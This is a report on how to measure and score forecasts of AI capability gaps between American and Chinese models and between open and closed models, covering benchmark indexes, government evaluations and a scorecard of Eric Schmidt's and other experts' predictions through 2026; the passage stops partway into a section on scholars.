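# Forecasts of AI capability gaps between countries and companies, and how they fared

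## What a capability gap is and how a forecast of one can be scored

In artificial intelligence, a capability gap is the time between one developer or country reaching a level of performance and a rival reaching the same level. People usually measure it in months and also call it a "lag." Most forecasts since 2017 have been about three gaps: between the United States and China, between models that companies keep on their own servers and models that anyone can download, and between the leading company and all the others. A government that restricts chip sales to hold a rival back needs to know whether the rival is behind and whether the gap is growing. Officials, executives, scholars and crowds of amateur forecasters have made predictions, often without saying what they were measuring or when the prediction should come true.

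### Basic terms

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given date. Companies hold some models back, so in this report the word means the most capable released models unless stated otherwise. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability rather than a fixed amount of training compute, with a boundary that moves as the technology advances. For example, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now.

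Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A closed model is available only through its developer's service. The best open-weight models of 2026 come from China, but some Chinese models are closed, including some of Alibaba's, and OpenAI has released open weights. Forecasts about China and about open models therefore overlap but need separate scoring.

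Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes the chips, software and data centres in the term. Analysts measure compute in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Effective compute also counts better methods, so a developer with twice the chips and a training method three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. Export controls are the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can partly make up for a follower's shortage of compute.

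A benchmark tests models on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks become less useful over time because models reach the top marks within months or a few years, and because test questions leak into training data and inflate the scores, a problem known as contamination.

### Looking back and looking forward

The time by which a follower trails a leader can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level.

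Suppose company A releases a model that scores 50 on some test in June 2025, and another that scores 80 in December 2025. Company B also releases a model in December 2025, and it scores 50. The backward-looking gap is six months, because B has just matched the score A reached six months earlier. The forward-looking gap is the time B will take to reach 80, which nobody can know yet. If B reaches 80 in December 2026, that gap is twelve months. In that case, a commentator who said in December 2025 that B was six months behind and another who said B needed a year to catch up would both have been right.

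For an open model released on date D, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the backward-looking gap as D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. The forward-looking gap is a forecast until the follower catches up. *How far behind are open models?* (Håvard Tveit Ihle and colleagues, 2026) measures the time from when a closed model first crosses a given score to when an open model crosses the same score. It assigns each gap to the open model's release date because many of the most recent gaps have not yet closed, and a series arranged by the closed model's date would leave out the gaps that are taking longest to close.

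The two gaps can differ a good deal. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put it about five months behind, looking backward. It also projected that Chinese models would take eleven months to match Mythos Preview, a stronger model from the American company Anthropic. Those eleven months run from Mythos Preview's launch in April. A forward-looking claim needs a stated starting day, since the same projection counted from July gives less than eight months.

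Smaller choices also affect the measured gap. Developers release models in steps, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. An analyst can use the leader's model just above, use the one just below, or fit smooth trend lines through both developers' scores. scaling01 reports a range from the first two methods and a separate trend estimate. The date of measurement matters too. If a follower releases a model that matches the leader's performance from six months earlier, then releases nothing for four months, it is ten months behind just before its next release. Epoch AI therefore computes the gap for every day of a period and averages the results.

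These are all lags between release dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes them from the time a particular user, such as a hacker or a hospital's security team, needs to get an adequate substitute. A forecast of either one is not evidence about the other.

### Why points and percentages are not months

Newspapers often report a gap as a difference in scores. The trouble is that scores and time do not move together, and the mathematics behind the best-known capability scale shows why. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score of a model on a benchmark as

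score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Near either end the curve is almost flat, so a large gain in capability barely changes the score.

Now take an invented leader and follower who each gain one unit of capability a year, with the follower always exactly twelve months behind. On a benchmark with α = 1 their scores would be:

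| Year | Leader | Follower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |

Someone who looked only at the last column would announce that the follower had almost caught up. The follower has not gained a day.

A percentage of a rating is a poor measure of a capability gap, because the zero of the rating scale is arbitrary. The Next Web (2026) reported in April, from Stanford University's annual AI Index, that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "collapsed to 2.7%", from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2026 figure comes from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers and the votes are used to calculate ratings like those of chess players. The top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one 1,464, and the difference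 of 39 points is 2.7% of 1,464. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no ranking and no predicted vote, but it would reduce the gap to 1.6%. Under the standard chess formula, a 39-point lead means winning about 56% of the votes, which is a meaningful measure of the gap but doesn't show how far behind the Chinese model is in time. Subtracting the 2026 figure from the 2023 figures wouldn't show how much the gap shrank, because they measure different things.

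The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids some of this. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues to combine many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. A ten-point difference is meant to represent the same step anywhere on the scale, although this depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

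A lag in months has to be measured from release dates, because converting a gap in points using the frontier's rate of improvement can give a different answer. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026. At that pace, an eight-point gap would equal a lag of nearly eight months. Yet when Epoch compared release dates in May 2026, it found an average gap of eight points between open and closed models but an average lag of only four months. Part of the difference comes from how Epoch defined catching up. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. When it required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. An earlier Epoch estimate had paired a seven-point gap with a three-month lag.

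### From a loose claim to a scoreable one

The claim "China is years behind" needs a date, a measure and a threshold before people can check it and agree on whether it is right. The date could be 31 December 2025, and the measure could be the ECI score of each country's best released model. A reasonable minimum threshold is 24 months, because "years" is plural. The forecast would then be that the best Chinese model released by 31 December 2025 will score no higher on the ECI than the best American model released by 31 December 2023.

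The speaker may object, sometimes fairly, that this is not what they meant. The choice of measure in particular can change the verdict. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on its own tests, some of them non-public, while the developer's chosen benchmarks implied a gap of about two months. Ihle and colleagues also found larger gaps on private tests than on public ones. The difference doesn't affect the verdict on the claim above, since both figures are far short of 24 months, but it would decide the verdict on a claim that China was "within six months". It therefore makes sense to score a forecast on more than one measure and to trust the verdict most where the measures agree.

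A single index also hides differences between fields. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on an image benchmark, so a forecast about coding should be scored on a coding benchmark. Epoch refits its index as results come in, which can slightly change the scores of old models, so when the outcome is close, the scorer has to say which version of the index they used.

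Forecasting sites specify in advance much of how a forecast will be scored. For example, the Metaculus question *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) set a deadline and a yes-or-no outcome, and it resolved as yes in May 2024. The main difficulty in such a question is defining "frontier AI lab".

A forecast can receive one of five verdicts. Suppose the follower is 12 months behind, and a forecaster says the gap will be at least 24 months two years later. If the gap is then 26 months, the forecast was **right**. If it is 16 months, the forecast was **right in direction but wrong in size**, because the gap widened by much less than predicted. If it is 8 months, the forecast was **wrong**. Until the two years are up, the forecast is **not yet due**. A forecast **cannot be scored** if it is too vague, such as a claim that the follower will "struggle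 to keep pace", or if it depends on a condition that never came about, such as the United States banning all chip sales.

A forecast that followers will "never" catch up is wrong as soon as one does, but there is no date at which it can be scored as right, so the best verdict it can receive is "not yet due".

### Scoring probabilities and dates

Marking a forecast right or wrong is too crude when it is stated as a probability, because someone who gives events a 70% chance expects about three in ten of them not to happen. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

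Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the gap will be under twelve months on a certain date. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it is and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful mark to beat. Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says so can expect an average of 0.21, while one who says 100% gets 0 seven times in ten and 1 the other three, for an average of 0.30. A single score is weak evidence of skill, and ten questions that all depend on the same surprise release provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

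The Brier score does not work for a median date or duration. A median of June 2027 means that the forecaster sees an even chance of the event coming before or after that month. If it comes in March 2026, there is no single probability to compare with a 1 or a 0. A better test is whether the outcome falls inside the forecaster's stated range. With an 80% range of January 2026 to December 2030, March 2026 counts as a success, though the event came earlier than the median. If June 2027 passes without the event, the forecast fails only if the event still has not happened by the end of 2030. A fifty-year range is nearly always right but is too wide to be useful. Well-calibrated 80% ranges should also miss about one time in five. If the forecaster gave a median and no range, a scorer can only report how far the event fell before or after the median.

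### Which forecasts to score

From here on, this report scores only forecasts that have a date, a known source and an outcome that an outsider can check. This excludes much of what people have said about the AI race, including most speeches. It also favours forecasters who were precise enough to be proved wrong.

A second bias is that people remember spectacular failures better than accurate forecasts. When an executive calls it hopeless to compete and a competitor appears within two years, journalists keep repeating the quotation. Few people quote an analyst who correctly predicted that the gap would stay at roughly half a year. Predictions collected from articles and interviews therefore include too many spectacular failures, and the share that were wrong probably overstates how often forecasters err. Forecasting sites and expert surveys have less of this bias because they record every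 answer before anyone knows the outcome, so their error rates deserve more weight than a tally of famous quotations.

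## Measured gaps between American and Chinese models, 2023 to 2026

Since late 2024, the best Chinese model has been three to eight months behind the best American one, according to most measurements in months. Measurements in percentages suggest a much smaller gap, such as the 3% that Bloomberg's analysts reported in October 2026. Anyone scoring a forecast about China has to know why the figures differ, because a forecaster can usually find one that supports the forecast.

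### The Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a method from psychological testing that suits exams in which different students answer different questions. The method is useful for comparing AI models because hardly any two have been tested on exactly the same benchmarks. The index draws on more than 45 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Kimi K2* page.

The formula in the previous section predicts a score from a model's capability, a benchmark's difficulty and the benchmark's slope. None of these values is known in advance, so Epoch estimates them all together, choosing the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. Suppose model A gets 50% on an easy test and model B gets 50% on a hard one. Those results alone don't show which model is more capable. But if a third model got 90% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, Epoch would estimate that B is as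 capable as the third model and much more capable than A.

Epoch AI found that, by this measure, every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. To calculate the gap, Epoch lists the models that set a national record when they came out. It drops the first on each side, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B, because both were probably below the true frontier. For each day, it then takes the best Chinese score and counts back to when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal.

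The maximum lag of 14 months dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4, released in March 2023. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Because the American record barely rose for so long, a modest Chinese improvement could remove most of the lag. In Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026, DeepSeek-V2 reached 124.6 in May 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B reached 129.1 that September, slightly higher than the four-month-old GPT-4o. Chinese developers had covered 14 months of American progress in about four months, but that progress amounted to less than three points.

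Epoch's refits can also change a close result. In its December 2025 data, no Chinese model had caught up with OpenAI's o3, released that April. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 and o3 scored 146.8. In the September 2026 data, the same two models score 146.1 and 147.1, close enough to count as equal under Epoch's rule. The change cuts the lag in November 2025 from nearly seven months to about five. It would also make a forecast that no Chinese model would match o3 in 2025 wrong instead of right.

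### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the American government's AI testing group within the standards institute NIST, evaluated DeepSeek first. Its September 2025 report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind".

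CAISI did not report a lag in months against which that phrase could be checked. It also tested models from only one Chinese company, DeepSeek. In Epoch's December 2025 scores, a model Alibaba released in July 2025 was almost seven points ahead of DeepSeek V3.1, so CAISI's evaluation was a poor guide to how far behind China was.

CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking and published the results in December 2025. It called the model the most capable from China at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The results varied a great deal by subject. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on one mathematics competition, against GPT-5's 92%, but 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, against GPT-5's 74%. The model also did worse than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on both cyber benchmarks and the software benchmark. Opus 4 was five and a half months older, so Kimi K2 Thinking lagged by at least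 that long on those tasks.

CAISI first gave a figure in months in May 2026, when it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI also uses item response theory, in a simpler form than Epoch's. It models the chance that a model solves a single task as

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. There is no slope to estimate. CAISI works with individual tasks, where Epoch works with whole benchmarks, and it gives equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It converts the result to a scale on which 200 points multiply the odds of success by about three.

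DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model solves a certain task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The individual benchmarks show where that difference comes from:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics competition) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
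| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (private software test) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71% | 32% |

The two models score almost the same on well-known public tests, some of which have scores close to the maximum. Their scores differ by more than 30 points on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, the two benchmarks that CAISI describes as held out and uncontaminated. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks, which implied a lag of about two months, included neither.

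CAISI belongs to a government that has an interest in the result, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the scores, and Epoch's independent index supports its figure. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Epoch gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.2 points and GPT-5 150.0, which also implies a lag of eight and a half months.

Eight months is a sound estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, but it is probably too long for China's best models. CAISI called V4 Pro the best Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher on Epoch's index, at 151.0, and was five to six and a half months behind. The two models' margins of error overlap, so their order is uncertain. Forecasts about the Chinese frontier still should not be scored on DeepSeek alone.

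### Votes and percentages

Stanford's AI Index measures the gap between American and Chinese models using scores based on Arena's votes. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reported that in May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led Dola-Seed 2.0, a Chinese model, by 39 points, or 2.7%.

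Nearly all the narrowing between May 2023 and March 2026 happened before March 2025, and the gap grew over the following year. In February 2025, DeepSeek R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by only 0.4%, about six points, according to a Stanford figure reported in Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Under the chess formula, the best American model would have won about 85% of votes against the best Chinese one in May 2023, 51% in February 2025 and 56% in March 2026.

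China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quoted Stanford's conclusion that the gap had "effectively closed" and added that the two countries' models had traded the lead several times since early 2025. If so, the Chinese leads were short, judging by the State of AI Report, an annual review, which stated in mid-2026 that no Chinese model had taken and held first place on Arena's overall leaderboard.

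Arena measures what people prefer, which matters to a company choosing a chatbot. Voters cannot easily judge whether a long proof is correct or a program will fail next month, so a model can do well on Arena and still be weak at the work governments worry about.

Bloomberg Intelligence estimates the gap between American and Chinese models from their scores on the LiveBench benchmark. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reported its July estimate that the gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, after the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2. In October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 3%.

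The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gave the scores behind the October figure in *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a gap of 2.3 points, or about 3% of the higher score. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth in the world, and Bloomberg analyst Robert Lea warned that such rankings change.

A percentage of a LiveBench score makes more sense than a percentage of an Arena rating, because zero on LiveBench means that a model got nothing right. The percentage gap still depends on how hard the questions are. If half the questions were replaced with ones both models could answer, the gap would fall from 3% to a little over 1% with no change in either model. The top score of 83.4 leaves some room for improvement, so a ceiling on scores probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 15%. Chinese models gained ground on LiveBench in 2026, but the percentages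 don't show how many months they gained.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. Many American executives and officials had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the release as resetting the race overnight.

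K3's best results came in programming and design. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, noted that K3 led Arena's leaderboard for front-end code, the part of a website that users see. K3 scored 1,679 points, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 48-point lead means winning about 57% of the votes against Fable 5. Moonshot also published 35 benchmark results of its own, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12.

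The broader indexes disagree about how far behind K3 was. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). K3 came third, after Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, based on the ages of the nearest American models on either side. K3 scored above Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and below Fable 5, which was 37 days old.

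Epoch had not yet scored K3, so scaling01 applied Epoch's method to results published by Epoch and Moonshot. That gave a preliminary score of 155.5 and a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch later scored K3 at 157.3, which gives the same range because K3 still falls between GPT-5.3 Codex, from early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March.

The difference comes partly from the choice of tasks. scaling01 calculated that agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. Epoch's index has more difficult mathematics, where K3 was weaker. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

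A less obvious reason, which explains much of the disagreement about K3, is that the two indexes rate OpenAI's spring models differently. K3 was close to Opus 4.8 on both, slightly above it on the Artificial Analysis index and 0.4 points below it on Epoch's. The lag depends on when an American model first reached K3's level. No American model older than Fable 5 scored higher than K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, but GPT-5.4 Pro had done so on Epoch's in March. OpenAI's Pro models are more expensive versions of its standard ones, and without them K3's lag on Epoch's index would be 2.8 to 4.4 months.

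Epoch's 90% interval for K3 is also wide, running from 154.7 to 159.7. If we take the American scores as exact, K3's lag is seven to eight months at the bottom of that interval and three to four and a half months at the top.

K3 was weakest in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it together and published the results in July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). ExploitBench measures how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76% (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). K3 never reached the most serious level, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws.

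The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

The institutes did not say how many months K3 lagged behind. They called the results preliminary and based K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they compared K3 with what those models can do rather than what customers can get from them. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness, since Anthropic's filters block the kind of cyber answers a rival would need to copy.

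All these comparisons leave out models that American companies had built but not released, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Compared with released American models, K3 was one to two months behind on everyday agent and programming work, about five months behind on a broad index, and at least seven months behind on very hard mathematics. A forecast that China would be "within three months" by mid-2026 would be right on the first measure and wrong on the other two.

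### Whether the gap is widening or closing

In May 2026, CAISI put the American lead at roughly eight months. Comparing that with Epoch's seven-month average, and especially with the gap of about four months in early 2025, suggests that the gap was widening, though CAISI did not say so. Stanford and Bloomberg, however, both reported that the gap had almost closed.

Epoch's scores cover the whole period on one scale, so they allow a direct test. The table compares Chinese models that set a national record with the American models available when each Chinese model was released. Both lags end at that release. The shorter lag starts with the first American model that scored higher, and the longer one starts with the last American record that the Chinese model had passed.

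| Chinese model | Released | Points behind the best American model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 3.0 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.6 | 3.0–4.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1.1–4.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 (update) | May 2025 | 5.1 | 5.3–8.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 2.7 | 3.3–3.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 6.7–7.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 6.9 | 5.7–7.6 |
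| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 7.6 | 5.0–6.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 8.2 | 5.2–6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4–5.3 |

Measured in points, the gap widened and then narrowed, so both readings are right about different periods. It grew from about three points in July 2025 to nearly 11 in late April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. CAISI was testing DeepSeek V4 Pro that month. Stanford's figures, which rise from 0.4% in February 2025 to 2.7% in March 2026, also fit a widening gap, although most newspapers reported them as showing a narrowing one. Between 23 April and 16 July, the highest Chinese score rose by 6.3 points and the highest American score by 0.8, which is the narrowing that Bloomberg reported.

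The lag in months shows no clear trend. It rose and fell during 2025, then gradually shrank from about six or seven months to about five in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 is a little lower, at four months, partly because Epoch treats close scores differently in that comparison.

K3 also appears to continue the earlier trend. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator thezvi pointed out that its preliminary, unofficial score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Epoch's score was 1.8 points higher than scaling01's estimate, a difference equal to nearly seven weeks of progress at the American frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Other Chinese companies were close behind. In August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 155.2.

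Chinese experts have estimated shorter lags. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and has been two to three months behind since. The more recent estimate is close to K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index but about half its lag on Epoch's. Yu Xiaohui, former president of a Chinese government research academy, said Chinese models were broadly comparable to American ones in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use, which is close to what CAISI found.

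Epoch's data of 1 September include models released up to mid-August. K3 still had the highest Chinese score, so the passage of time alone had increased the lag to between six and seven months by that date. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came out later that month, and Bloomberg's 3% is the newest figure that includes it. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a lag of up to nine months, which is a projection rather than a measurement.

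The fairest standard for judging the national forecasts below is that Chinese models trailed American ones by about six months throughout 2025 and 2026, give or take two or three months. Forecasts of a gap of several years are wrong on every measure from mid-2024 onwards, as are forecasts that China would be clearly ahead by 2026. A forecast that depends on whether the lag was four months or eight can be judged only against a named index.

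| Date | Models compared | Measure | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Best Chinese model and GPT-4 | Arena votes | Over 300 points | Rogelberg |
| May 2024 | First Chinese model to match GPT-4 | Epoch index | 14 months | Epoch AI |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek R1 and o1 | Arena votes | 0.4% | Caixin |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 and best American model tested | Software and cyber tests | American model solved over 20% more tasks | NIST |
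| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4 | Software and cyber tests | At least 5.5 months | Calculated from CAISI's scores |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | Epoch index | Average 7 months, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | Dola-Seed 2.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Arena votes | 39 points, or 2.7% | Rogelberg |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American frontier | CAISI's tests in five fields | About 8 months | CAISI |
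| May 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | LiveBench | 9% | ChinaTechNews.com Staff |
| June 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | LiveBench | 6% | ChinaTechNews.com Staff |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American frontier | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American frontier | Epoch index | 4.4–5.3 months | Calculated from Epoch AI's scores |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and leading American models | ExploitBench | 32% against 76% | The Decoder |
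| 1 September 2026 | Kimi K3 and American frontier | Epoch index | 5.9–6.8 months | Calculated from Epoch AI's scores |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best model | LiveBench | 3% | China Daily |

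## Expert judgements that China was years behind, or about to overtake

Between 2017 and 2024, the public heard about the AI gap mostly from individual experts, who relied on visits, conversations and the latest model releases. Most correctly identified the leading country. Those who thought China was behind tended to overstate the gap, often by a factor of about two. All predictions that China would be ahead by a date that has now passed were wrong.

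Many of these experts were estimating the gap as it stood when they spoke, so in this section "right in direction but wrong in size" means that the speaker named the right leader but badly misjudged how far ahead it was.

### Eric Schmidt's estimates, 2017 to 2026

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has estimated the gap in public repeatedly since 2017, so his forecasts are unusually easy to check. In November 2017 an audience member at a Washington think tank asked him how likely the United States was to stay dominant for five years. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he assumed that the American lead would last and that China would catch up "extremely quickly". In five years the two would "kind of be at the same level, possibly". He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United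 States by then. He expected China to catch up because its programmers kept winning coding contests and it had a national plan, while the United States was cutting research money and turning away foreign scientists.

The press made this into a bolder forecast. Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), attributes to Schmidt a date he gave only when summarising the Chinese government's plan. Defense One also quoted him as saying "and then that China will catch up". The word "then", which is not in the transcript, puts the catching up after the five years. His forecast did well as Defense One worded it, but in the transcript he expected rough parity by November 2022, which was wrong. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), found that Chinese labs took one and a half to two years to match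 GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

By October 2023 Schmidt thought China was "a couple years behind", according to Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023). Chinese developers had started late, lacked training data in Chinese and had lost access to the best American chips a year earlier. He still predicted that "they're going to win", without saying when. In May 2024 he put the American lead at "two or three years, probably", which he called an eternity in his world, according to Analytics India Magazine. That month DeepSeek-V2 became the first Chinese model to match GPT-4, released 14 months earlier.

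Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt changed his mind in late 2024. He told Bloomberg that he had believed China was two to two and a half years behind, but "I'm now wrong" (excerpted in CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*). He said Chinese companies had just released models he had never thought possible, including Alibaba's Qwen, and that China had either caught up or was very close behind. At Harvard that November, he said he had expected chip controls to hold China back, and they "worked for a while", but Chinese firms had found enough chips anyway. Mao and Patel (2024), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*, reported that he said China now led, but none of their quotations from the talk put China ahead. In a December interview with ABC, *Chinese AI technology has caught up at a 'remarkable' speed* (2024), he said China had caught up in the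 previous six months, as Quartz reported.

His newspaper article of January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1, makes fewer predictions that can be scored. Xinhua's *Former Google CEO calls DeepSeek "turning point" for AI race* (2025) summarises it as a call for more American open-source work and more spending on infrastructure. That June, Fortune (2025) reported his hypothetical scenario in which a rival was about six months behind.

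In May 2026, shortly after DeepSeek released V4, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt said that China was now no more than six months behind, whereas a year earlier he had thought it was one to two years behind. The remarks appear in CEOInterviews' *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), and ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026) confirmed them. He repeated the six-month figure on 22 October, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026).

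| Date | What Schmidt said | Measured gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | American lead lasts five years | 18–24 months to match GPT-3 | Right |
| November 2017 | Roughly level by November 2022, "possibly" | 18–24 months to match GPT-3 | Wrong |
| October 2023 | China "a couple years behind" | 14 months at most | Right in direction but wrong in size |
| May 2024 | China two or three years behind | 14 months | Right in direction but wrong in size |
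| Late 2024 | China level or very close behind | 3–4 months in September, 1–4 in January | Right |
| May 2026 | China within six months | 5–6 months | Right |
| October 2026 | China about six months behind | 6–7 months on 1 September | Right |

Epoch's index, the source for the gaps from 2023 onwards, supports his recent estimates of the gap but not his account of how it changed. In May 2025, when he remembers the gap being one to two years, the newest Chinese record-holder was five to eight and a half months behind. A year later the gap was five to six months, only a little smaller. Most of the fall he describes took place in 2024, and he said so at the time to at least two audiences. He may have lengthened his estimate again in early 2025, or he may be misremembering.

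### The scholars who said "years, not months"

Others shared Schmidt's 2023 view. In June of that year, Toner, Xiao and Ding argued in a Foreign Affairs essay, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, that American fear of China was a poor reason to avoid regulating AI. They wrote that on language models, "China trails years, not months" behind its competitors. Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years.

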